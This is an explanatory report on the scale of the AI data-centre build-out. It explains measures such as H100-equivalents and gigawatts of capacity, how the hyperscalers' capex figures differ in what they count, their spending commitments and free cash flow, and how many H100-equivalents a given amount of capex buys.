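# The scale of the AI data-centre build-out: reported investment, unreported capacity and estimates of total computing power

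## What is being built, and how is it measured?

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems. These computers use AI chips (or accelerators), which are processors designed to do a very large number of simple calculations at once. Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips, are the best known. Google has its TPU, Amazon its Trainium and Huawei its Ascend. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, technology companies' spending on such chips and the sites that house them has grown to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The companies report this spending but seldom say how many chips they have running, so figures for the physical size of the build-out are mostly outsiders' estimates.

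Many of the public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million H100s (the H100 was Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023 and 2024), and that the equivalent of perhaps 12 to 16 million H100s was running by then. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined power capacity of 19.6 gigawatts (GW; a gigawatt is a billion watts), compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database estimates that it covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity in early December 2026. The 90% interval is 30% to 79%, meaning that Epoch AI believes there is a 90% chance that the true share lies in that range.

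Forecasters want these totals because computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to AI progress. It limits how large a model a company can train and how many experiments its researchers can run. Data-centre construction begins long before the first chips start running, so Epoch AI treats it as an early signal of how fast AI development can expand. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives two reasons why governments want the totals too. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it is hard to judge that policy without knowing roughly how many chips each country has. Several governments also impose requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The investment now matters to economists as well. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4%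 of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom.

### What a site contains

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres and had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts its eventual cost at $32 billion and its construction time at around two years.

The AI chips sit in servers, alongside ordinary processors, memory and the links between chips. The servers go into racks, and switches and cables join the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one job. Nvidia's NVL72 rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws around 10 kilowatts. The NVL72's power draw is high even for an AI rack. *Capacity allocation and the next generation of AI-era KPIs* (2026), from the Uptime Institute,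 an industry body that studies data centres, describes racks above 50 kilowatts as increasingly common.

Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat, and fans alone cannot remove it from racks this dense. Operators therefore pump liquid through metal plates on the chips. The liquid passes its heat to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers outside. Power comes through a substation from the grid, from gas turbines on the site, or both, and diesel generators provide backup.

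The boundary between one data centre and the next is partly a convention. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or an operator, whether or not a network connects them. Claims about the world's largest data centre depend somewhat on that rule.

### Who takes part

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips. Most of them outsource manufacturing, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Huawei has had to use a separate manufacturing chain since US export controls limited its access to TSMC. Nvidia's chips often go to another company to be built into servers before they reach a data centre. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data lists Dell and Supermicro among these server makers.

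The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud and internet companies. In this report, the term covers Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that together they owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Site developers, such as Crusoe, build campuses where other companies run their machines. AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, make the models and rent most of their computing from hyperscalers and neoclouds.

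At Abilene, Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle owns the computers and OpenAI uses them. All three may legitimately mention the project in their own announcements, so adding those announcements together counts the same chips three times.

### H100-equivalents, dollars and watts

Raw chip counts are a poor measure of computing power, because the chips differ so much. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which expresses any collection of chips as the number of H100s with the same peak speed:

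H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second is the peak speed of one H100 in arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, a compact format now common in AI work. (Nvidia's data sheet gives double that figure, for a special mode that most work does not use.) Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which can perform about 4,600 trillion such operations per second, roughly 2.3 times as many as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed instead. The unit is based on chips' specified speeds, and performance on real work can differ.

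Converting chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) can greatly change a comparison. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2023 Google took delivery of about 388,000 TPU v5e chips, while Nvidia sold about 422,000 chips of its H100 line. In computing power, the Google chips came to only 77,000 H100e, less than a fifth of the Nvidia total. Epoch AI also puts both the number of AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and their combined H100e at about 20 million. These two figures match only because weaker older chips and stronger newer ones happen to average out near one H100.

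Spending is the easiest measure to find, because listed companies publish their capital expenditure (capex), the money they spend on long-lived assets such as land, buildings and servers. But a good part of capex buys no computing. Of the $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment in Epoch AI's cost model, $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. The performance each dollar buys also depends on the chip. Epoch AI's comparison of chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 found that a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought about seven times the performance of a dollar spent on the H20, a version that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market to satisfy export rules. The figure for Google's TPU v6e was more than twice that of the GB300, but the comparison favours the TPU because it uses what Google pays its suppliers, while the Nvidia figure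 uses a sale price that includes Nvidia's large margin.

A capacity figure in gigawatts can refer to several things. IT power is the peak electrical power of the computing equipment alone. Facility power is the peak for the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power at full load is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Operators usually publish ordinary PUE, which is the same ratio for energy used over a period such as a year. It tends to be slightly lower than peak PUE because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence about a site.

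Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB200 servers draw 1,530 watts for every 1,000 watts that their GPUs draw at full load. Switches and other shared equipment bring the IT power to about 1,740 watts, and at a peak PUE of 1.4 the site needs about 2,440. "A gigawatt of GPUs" therefore means nearly two and a half times as many chips as a gigawatt site can power. These figures are for peak load, and a site's average electricity consumption is typically 60% to 80% of its capacity.

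The definition of capacity can substantially change estimates of how many chips a company has. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* interprets these figures as most likely IT power. If OpenAI meant facility power, a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4 would leave only 1.4 to 1.6 GW for the computers at the end of 2025, and the estimate of the company's chips would fall proportionally.

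Even an exact figure for a site's IT power is not enough to determine how much computing it can do. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power of any known AI data centre, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, Elon Musk's AI company), has 946 megawatts, but Epoch AI puts it at 1.11 million H100e and New Carlisle at 818,000. Colossus 2 has almost 50% more computing power per megawatt because the two sites run different chips.

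### From announcement to use

Computing capacity passes through a series of stages on the way to doing useful work, and public figures refer to different ones.

| Stage | What has happened | Typical source of figures |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A company or government has stated a plan | Press releases, speeches |
| Contracted | A customer has signed up for future capacity | Cloud and supply deals |
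| Paid for | The owner or its lenders have spent the money | Capex in company accounts |
| Shipped | The chip seller has delivered the chips and recorded the sale | Sellers' earnings reports |
| Installed | The chips stand in racks at the site | Occasional company statements |
| Operating | The chips have power and are available for work | Power disclosures, satellite and drone images |
| Used for training | A developer runs training jobs on them | Developers' disclosures |

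The order can vary. For example, an owner may borrow the money and repay it years after the chips start running. But capacity takes time to move from one row to the next, and some never does. Crusoe cut its plans for the Goodnight data centre in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. In April 2026 Anthropic signed a multi-gigawatt expansion with Amazon, with a target of 1 GW of Trainium chips online that year. SpaceXAI was aiming for about 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2 in May 2026, and Epoch AI now counts 1.11 million there.

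The deployment lag is the time between a chip's recorded sale and the start of its operation. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that this customer may be a server assembler. The chips then have to reach their final owner, who must install them and switch them on. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI's range for operating capacity at the end of 2025 comes entirely from uncertainty about the lag. About 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

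Confusion between stages probably causes more errors in this subject than bad data does. Voronoi, which publishes data graphics, states that ten countries "operate" clusters with the combined power of 79 million H100s, citing Epoch AI data. That is about four times the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The most likely explanation is that the total includes clusters that companies had only planned.

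A figure can also mislead by being too low. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an independent count of known clusters, found 460,904 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and its close relatives) in operation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company shipped about 4 million Hoppers outside China by October 2025, so the index located just over a tenth of that number. The two figures are compatible because the index counts only chips that researchers could trace to a particular cluster, while Huang's figure covers all shipments outside China. The index's count is therefore not a world total.

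### Stock, ownership and purpose

Three more distinctions matter at every stage. The first is between the stock of computing capacity, which is all that exists at a given date, and the additions to it in a quarter or a year. Capex and chip sales measure additions, while the figure of 20 million H100e is an estimate of the stock. That estimate is strictly the sum of past sales, since Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, reasoning that recent sales are much larger than old ones. Epoch AI also reports that new computing capacity doubles every nine months, but this rate describes additions, and the stock can grow at a different rate.

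The owners and users of AI chips are often different companies too, because many users rent. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for example, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Alphabet owns more AI chips than any other firm, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets only some of them, because Alphabet rents many to cloud customers and uses others for search and advertising. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* shows that ownership is a poor guide to what a developer can use. A table that sets Google's chips beside OpenAI's probably compares what one company owns with what another rents.

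Lastly, computing can be divided by purpose. Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Developers also use a good deal of computing for experiments and for generating data. R&D compute includes training, experiments and data generation, but not serving customers. The same chips can often do all of these jobs, so even an accurate chip count does not show how much capacity goes to making new models. Power draw can differ between uses. According to Uptime Institute, training clusters often run close to their maximum power for long periods, while inference draws power more like conventional computing does.

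## What do the companies' spending figures count?

The companies' capex was already rising fast before 2026. Amazon's 2025 results imply capex of $128.3 billion that year, up from $77.7 billion in 2024. Alphabet spent $52.5 billion in 2024, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025). The quarterly figures and growth rates in Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026) imply that it spent about $91 billion in 2025. Meta (2025) expected to spend $70–72 billion that year.

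The table shows how spending has grown since then, in billions of dollars. For Meta, it gives only guidance, the company's forecast for the year.

| Company | July–Sept 2025 | July–Sept 2026 | Earlier guidance for 2026 | Latest guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 34.2 | about 76 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 24.0 | 51.4 | 180–190 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 34.9 | 45.2 | 190 | about 170 |
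| Meta | – | – | 115–135 | 130–145 |

Oracle does not fit the table, because its financial quarters end a month before the others' (in August rather than September, for example).

Amazon's capex for the latest quarter, about $76 billion, is calculated from its twelve-month totals, which were $169.0 billion at the end of June 2026 and $210.7 billion at the end of September. The $41.7 billion increase is how much more Amazon spent in the latest quarter than in the same quarter of 2025, when it spent $34.2 billion, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025). The same method gives about $172 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Amazon's guidance of $220 billion for the year therefore leaves about $48 billion for the last quarter, so either its spending will drop sharply or it will exceed its guidance. Alphabet, by contrast, must spend a record $63–73 billion in the last quarter to meet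 its plan.

The companies have given less guidance for 2027. Alphabet's managers said in July that capex would rise again, according to S&P Global (2026). 凤凰AI研究院's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026) puts Alphabet's 2027 capex above $300 billion, but does not make clear whether that is the company's guidance or someone else's forecast. Microsoft expects its capex to grow in the financial year to June 2027 but has not given a figure.

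### What each headline includes

The companies' headline figures all go by the name of capex, but they measure different things.

Amazon (2026) explains in its third-quarter results that it counts the cash it pays for property and equipment, minus incentives and the proceeds from selling such assets. The figure covers the whole company, including its retail warehouses. D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that the $220 billion for 2026 also includes robots and satellites. CRN reported that most of the $89.9 billion Amazon spent in the first nine months of 2025 went to its cloud business.

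Alphabet also reports cash purchases of property and equipment, but this figure leaves out some of the AI chips it pays for. Alphabet now sells complete TPU systems to other companies, and systems awaiting sale count as inventory, not capex. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion nine months later. Rijo notes that Alphabet did not explain the increase, though unsold TPU systems are a likely cause. Alphabet also rents computing power from other cloud companies because it doesn't have enough of its own, and that rent is an operating cost rather than capex.

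Microsoft and Meta include some leases in their headline spending figures. Accountants divide leases into finance leases, which resemble buying something on credit, and operating leases, which resemble ordinary rent. Microsoft's figure includes the full value of a finance lease when the lease begins. It also counts equipment when it arrives, even if Microsoft pays later. Meta's figure adds only the principal the company repays on finance leases each year.

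Suppose each company took on a $10 billion finance lease for 15 years. Microsoft's capex would rise by $10 billion at once. Meta's would rise by an average of about $0.7 billion a year, and Amazon's and Alphabet's would not rise.

Oracle mostly leases its buildings and buys the equipment inside them, as at Abilene. Equipment makes up about two-thirds of the total cost in Epoch AI's cost model, so a company with this arrangement could report nearly a third less capex than one that builds its own sites, for the same computing capacity.

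Such differences can change the companies' ranking. In July–September 2025 Microsoft's headline figure was $0.7 billion higher than Amazon's. According to Directions on Microsoft (2025), Microsoft's figure included finance leases for large data-centre sites, while Amazon's included no leases. If finance leases made up more than 2% of Microsoft's total, as they almost certainly did, Amazon spent more on outright purchases.

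Microsoft has since changed its capex figure without changing its building plans. In July 2026 it began to assume that its data centres and offices last 25 years instead of 15, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. Under one test in US accounting rules, a lease is a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's remaining life, which companies commonly take to mean at least 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so the same contract can become an operating lease and no longer count towards capex.

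This change lowered Microsoft's guidance for 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion, as CFO Dive reported. The old figure matched the top of Alphabet's range at the time, $180–190 billion, and the new one was below that range. In October Microsoft lowered its guidance again, to about $170 billion, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026).

### Buildings and chips

Microsoft divides its capital spending into long-lived assets, such as land and buildings, and short-lived assets, mainly processors, which gives some indication of how much it spends on computers. Companies typically write off servers over about five or six years.

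About half of Microsoft's capital spending went to short-lived assets in July–September 2025. The share was about 66% in each of the next three quarters and about 75% in July–September 2026, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Spending on short-lived assets rose from $17 billion to $34 billion over the year, while spending on long-lived assets fell from $17 billion to $11 billion. 财联社 interprets the change as a decision to favour equipment that can earn revenue quickly.

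The new treatment of leases may explain most of the latest jump in the short-lived share. It cut Microsoft's guidance for 2026 by $15 billion but applied only from July, so it removed perhaps $7.5 billion a quarter, nearly all of it long-lived. Adding that back would bring long-lived spending to about $19 billion, slightly more than a year earlier. The short-lived share would then be about 64%, close to that of the preceding quarters, and total capex would have grown by about 50% over the year instead of the reported 30%. This calculation is rough because the effect may differ between the two quarters, but it suggests that Microsoft's building programme has not shrunk.

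S&P Global reported that Alphabet planned to put about 60% of its 2026 capex into servers and 40% into data centres and networking equipment. The 60% is not directly comparable with Microsoft's higher share because the categories differ. Alphabet groups networking equipment with buildings, whereas Epoch AI groups it with servers in its cost model, so Alphabet's equipment share would be higher than 60% on Epoch AI's definition.

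Even the share spent on equipment does not show how many chips were bought, because prices change. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that its spending on short-lived assets in the latest quarter included higher costs for memory and storage. Every AI server needs both, so some of the growth in capex in 2026 went on higher prices rather than more computing power, though Microsoft has not said how much.

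The timing of payments also makes capex harder to interpret. The owner of a large site pays for much of the land and construction before the first chip arrives, so capex in a given quarter includes money for buildings that will hold a later year's chips. Deposits to suppliers can have a similar effect, since companies pay them before the equipment arrives. Supplier credit has the opposite effect, because a company can have servers running before it has paid for them. Microsoft said its cash payments for property and equipment grew faster than its headline capex in the latest quarter, partly because of such gaps between receiving equipment and paying for it.

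### Spending and commitments

In October 2026 Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion of future spending commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The total is several times their annual capex because it counts money the companies have promised to pay under contracts that may run for decades. Most of it is contracted but not yet paid.

*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) divides the total into $1.3 trillion for leases that have not begun and $1.9 trillion for other orders. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion and Meta for more than $800 billion, together over half of the total. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet listed $1.08 trillion in its quarterly filing, with some payments due after 2031. That amount is more than five times Alphabet's planned capex for 2026.

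How much a commitment adds to annual spending depends on the length of the contract. A little under half of Meta's commitments, or roughly $400 billion, is for data-centre leases that have not started, some of which run for 30 years. If all of them ran that long, Meta would pay an average of about $13 billion a year, roughly a tenth of its planned capex for 2026. Shorter leases would raise the annual figure, but it would still be far below the headline total.

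Some of the money is not for data centres. Meta's commitments include consumer hardware for its Reality Labs division, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). The count also excludes items such as debt and the leases that the companies are already paying for. Microsoft's figure for purchase and construction orders is from the end of June, while the other figures come from the companies' latest accounts.

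Adding these commitments to forecasts of capex would count some spending twice, because an order for servers is a commitment today and becomes capex when the servers arrive or the company pays for them. Other commitments, such as energy contracts and operating leases, never become capex.

Part of the rise in the total since July comes from adding Oracle, which Bloomberg's July count of about $2.4 trillion did not include. Alphabet's own figures are easier to compare. It had $902 billion of commitments in July, according to 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元*, another report of Bloomberg's work. The increase of nearly $180 billion in three months was more than three times Alphabet's capex for the quarter. Alphabet is signing contracts much faster than it is spending, which is good evidence that it plans to keep building but little indication of how much computing power it has today.

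### Why totals for 2026 differ

News reports give many different totals for what "Big Tech" will spend on AI in 2026, mostly because they add up different things.

*Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) gives a widely quoted figure of $745 billion. The top figures in the companies' late-July guidance ranges add up to the same amount: $220 billion for Amazon, $205 billion for Alphabet, $175 billion for Microsoft and $145 billion for Meta. If the total was calculated this way, it assumes that every company will spend the maximum in its guidance.

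The total for the same four companies depends on which figures are added. Adding the bottom of each range to Microsoft's October guidance gives $715 billion, while adding the top of each range to Microsoft's figure from before the lease change gives $760 billion. The $45 billion difference is about as much as Microsoft spent in the latest quarter, and it arises without any disagreement about how much the companies are building.

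Totals for "hyperscaler" spending may cover different firms. Some analysts include Oracle, and others include neoclouds or the large Chinese internet companies. A rise from one report to the next may therefore reflect only a longer list of companies.

Analysts also differ on whether to count all capex or only the part for data centres. The $745 billion includes Amazon's warehouses and satellites, as well as servers that run ordinary websites and office software. An estimate limited to AI data centres has to exclude these items, and analysts must rely on their own assumptions to do this because the companies break down their spending differently. The result is closer to what most readers want to know, but less certain than the sum of the published figures.

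A list that includes both suppliers and customers can also count the same investment twice, as with the announcements about Abilene. Adding up only the capex of the companies that own the equipment avoids this.

### Capex and cash flow

Until recently the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres out of the cash that their businesses brought in. Several no longer can. The usual measure is free cash flow, which is operating cash flow (the cash a business generates from its ordinary activities) minus capex. Amazon's results show the change clearly, in billions of dollars:

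| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow | Capex | Capex as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 115.9 | 77.7 | 67% |
| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 89% |
| December 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 92% |
| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 99% |
| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | 105% |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | 125% |

Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of $1.2 billion in the year to March, but an outflow of $7.6 billion three months later and $42.4 billion by September. Free cash flow fell because capex grew by 82% in the year to September 2026, while operating cash flow grew by 29%.

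Alphabet's free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion in July–September 2026, its second negative quarter in a row (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Alphabet still made a profit of $26.2 billion, because accountants spread the cost of servers and buildings over the years they are used. Its depreciation charge for the quarter was $8.4 billion, against capex of $51.4 billion. Profits will come under more pressure as depreciation catches up with this spending.

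A single quarter can exaggerate the problem. Changes in items such as inventory, unpaid customer bills and taxes absorbed $17.4 billion of Alphabet's cash in the quarter. Without them, its operating cash flow would have been about $60 billion, enough to cover that quarter's capex but less than the $63–73 billion it needs to spend in the last quarter of 2026. Its free cash flow over the twelve months to September was still positive, at $19.7 billion, but 73% lower than a year earlier.

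Meta's free cash flow has also turned negative. Oracle's was the first to do so, and the company expects it to become positive again in 2028. Microsoft's is still positive, though its headline capex has grown more slowly than Alphabet's or Amazon's, partly because of the lease change.

These companies can keep building while their free cash flow is negative, because they are profitable and can borrow or sell shares. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from new notes (a form of debt) and $12.4 billion from new shares in July–September, more than four times its cash shortfall for the quarter. It also bought back none of its own shares, although it had been buying them back a year earlier.

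Capex cannot keep growing at its recent pace on internal cash alone. If Amazon's operating cash flow grew by another 29%, it would reach about $217 billion in the year to September 2027, only about $6 billion more than Amazon's capex in the past year. The gap could be wider at Alphabet. Its operating cash flow was about $180 billion in the year to September 2026, and it grew by 13% in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, it would reach a little over $200 billion after another year. If Alphabet's capex passes $300 billion in 2027, the company would have to find nearly $100 billion elsewhere.

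Faster revenue growth would ease the constraint. Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and Alphabet's cloud revenue doubled in the year to September 2026. If the cash they bring in grows at a similar rate, the companies could spend much more than these calculations imply. Investors have been less confident. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10% after its October results, and Amazon's fell by 7% in after-hours trading. Gartner, a research firm, has warned that much of the industry's spending may never pay off.

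Forecasts that extend the 2024 to 2026 growth in capital spending depend increasingly on what lenders and shareholders will accept. Oracle is trying to reduce its upfront payments on projects by using supplier credit and advance payments from customers. These arrangements can keep construction going when a company is short of cash, but they pass some of the risk to its suppliers and customers.

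## How much computing capacity does the money buy?

Converting capex into computing power takes two numbers: the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre, and the computing power that a gigawatt can run. Epoch AI's cost model puts the first at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. For the second, Abilene is a convenient example. In March 2026 it had about 510,000 H100e and 590 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI, or about 864,000 H100e per gigawatt. For $100 billion of capex, the calculation is:

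- $100 billion ÷ $38 billion per GW ≈ 2.6 GW of IT power
- 2.6 GW × 864,000 H100e per GW ≈ 2.3 million H100e

About $100 billion buys roughly twice the computing power of Colossus 2, at roughly $44,000 per H100e. About $68 billion of the money pays for servers and networks, and the other $32 billion for land, buildings and utility works.

The answer holds only if all the money goes to AI data centres and the chips deliver as much computing per gigawatt as Abilene's. Even then, the chips may not start running until well after the company has paid for them.

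### The cost of a gigawatt

Epoch AI uses the same cost per gigawatt for every site, whatever chips it contains, because the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed. In its cost breakdown for a hypothetical 1 GW site, Epoch AI calculates the number of servers from the power draw of an NVL72 rack. It takes server prices from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, and building costs from an index compiled by the consultancy Turner & Townsend. It also assumes that all power comes from the grid, so a site with its own gas turbines would probably cost more.

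Bernstein, an investment research firm, bases its estimates on interviews with industry experts, supply-chain surveys and company disclosures. In October 2026 it put the cost per gigawatt of facility power at $36.5 billion with Nvidia's GB200 and $39.5 billion with Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, as 财联社 reported. Bernstein assumes a PUE of 1.15, so its GB200 figure works out at about $42 billion per gigawatt of IT power, 10% more than Epoch AI's. The gap is wider for facility power, where Epoch AI's typical cost is $30 billion, because Epoch AI assumes that cooling and losses take more of the power, leaving less for servers.

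Bernstein's results support the idea that cost per gigawatt depends little on the choice of chip. A Rubin rack costs $7.52 million and draws 220 kilowatts, while one of Google's TPUv7 systems costs $2.69 million and draws 80 kilowatts. A gigawatt site therefore holds about 3,557 Rubin racks or 9,783 TPU systems, and the computing hardware costs $26–27 billion either way. Across the five designs that Bernstein compared, the total cost per gigawatt ranges from $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion. The estimates for Google's and OpenAI's chips are the least certain, because those companies publish less about their hardware.

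Estimates of construction costs also agree fairly well. Bernstein puts the cost of everything outside the racks at $12.7 billion per gigawatt. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates construction costs of about $4 billion for a 400-megawatt site in the United States, or $10 billion per gigawatt, compared with $6 billion per gigawatt in China.

Nvidia's own figure is much higher. The company told investors in 2025 that a gigawatt costs $50–60 billion, so $100 billion would buy only 1.7 to 2 GW. Bernstein's estimate at the time was $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article. Bernstein attributed the difference to Nvidia having later, more expensive generations of chips in mind. Nvidia also has an interest in a high figure, because it makes the market for its products look larger.

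### How much of the capex goes to AI

The companies do not publish the AI share of their capex, but it can be estimated from Nvidia's sales. Analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024 and Meta for about 11%. Epoch AI converted these shares into dollars and divided the amounts by each company's capex. The estimated share of capex going to Nvidia rose quickly through 2023 and reached about 30% in 2024.

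AI's share of the money was probably larger than 30%, because Nvidia receives only part of what an AI data centre costs. In Bernstein's 2025 breakdown, GPUs make up 39% of the cost and networking another 13%. If Nvidia supplied only the GPUs, its 30% of capex would imply an AI share of about 77%. If it also supplied all the networking, the AI share would be about 58%. The calculation is rough, partly because the breakdown describes GB200 sites and most of the chips sold in 2024 were older. It also leaves out AI buildings that were still waiting for their chips, so the true share could be higher.

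Other estimates of Nvidia's share of Microsoft's capex are well above 30%. Catenaa's *Nvidia’s Rise Fueled By Fellow Magnificient Seven Members* (2025) cites a Bloomberg estimate of 47%. The difference may come from how capex is defined, since Microsoft's headline figure includes finance leases and its figure for cash purchases does not. Platformonomics (2024), a blog that follows technology companies' capex, estimated 43% for the last quarter of 2023 from the large unnamed customers in Nvidia's accounts. Epoch AI warns that these customers are generally server makers and other intermediaries, which makes that method less reliable. Omdia, a research firm, also estimated 43%, as the NZ Herald reported, but this was Nvidia's share of the world's spending on servers in 2024, which excludes land and buildings.

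Epoch AI also used capex to adjust its estimates for 2025. If Meta had still provided 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, the share of Meta's capex going to Nvidia would have fallen that year. That seemed unlikely while AI was driving Meta's spending, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share of the revenue to about 13%. A separate calculation that starts from capex gives 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, compared with the 13% and 21% that Epoch AI adopted. These figures are reassuringly close, but capex is not a fully independent check because Epoch AI had already used it to adjust its estimates.

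The method works for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia, but not for Google and Amazon, which buy large numbers of their own chips. Amazon's capex also includes its warehouses. Alphabet spent about $18 billion more than Meta in 2025, but analysts believe Google bought less from Nvidia than Meta did. Google's own chips, called TPUs, could explain the difference, since Google spent $12–13 billion on the chips alone, and the servers and buildings for them probably cost several times as much.

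The split between buildings and equipment also varies. Equipment makes up 68% of the cost in Epoch AI's model, but about half of Microsoft's $21.4 billion of capex in January–March 2025 went to long-lived assets, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. If a company spends $50 billion out of $100 billion on AI equipment, it gets about 1.7 million H100e, compared with 2.5 million if it spends $75 billion, the same share as in Microsoft's latest quarter. A company that spends less on equipment now may catch up later, when it fills the buildings it has already paid for.

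### A dollar in 2023 and a dollar in 2026

The choice of chip affects the estimate even more than the AI share does. The table shows how much computing power $100 billion of capex buys, in millions of H100e.

| Chips | All capex goes to AI | 75% goes to AI | 60% goes to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Abilene's actual ratio | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| GB200, from specifications | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
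| Rubin, from specifications | 5.7 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

The first three rows use Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. The H100 row relies on CoreWeave's disclosures for 2024, when the company added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU. A GB200-generation GPU needs about 2,080 watts but has roughly the computing power of 2.5 H100s. The Rubin row uses Bernstein's October cost figure and its estimate that a Rubin rack has 3.5 times the 8-bit performance of a rack from Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200.

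Abilene runs Blackwell chips, but its computing power per gigawatt is 28% below what their specifications imply, possibly because some of its power capacity was ready before the chips that will use it. Colossus 2, at about 1.17 million H100e per gigawatt, is close to what the specifications imply. Abilene's ratio is therefore a conservative estimate for a site full of Blackwell chips and far too low for one full of Rubin chips.

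Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar for the chips alone, excluding servers and buildings, grew by about 49% a year after inflation from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%). It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while the H100 dominated sales, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

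Average performance per dollar also depends on who is buying, because Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at cost. A shift towards Google's TPUs therefore raises the measured average even if no chip has improved.

Rising component prices have offset part of the gain in 2026. The price of flash memory, used for storage, rose about elevenfold between April 2023 and May 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's account of a Bernstein report from June. Bernstein expected memory and storage to add $3.2 million to the cost of each Rubin rack, compared with about $2 million at older prices. It estimated that each rack would cost $9.1 million and a gigawatt of Rubin capacity would cost $47.3 billion.

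By October, Bernstein had cut its estimate of the rack's cost to $7.52 million. It expected high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with the GPU, to cost less, and it assumed less storage in each rack. Some of the reduction came from no longer counting certain external storage as part of the rack. At the June cost, $100 billion would buy 4.7 million H100e of Rubin capacity, a million fewer than at the October cost.

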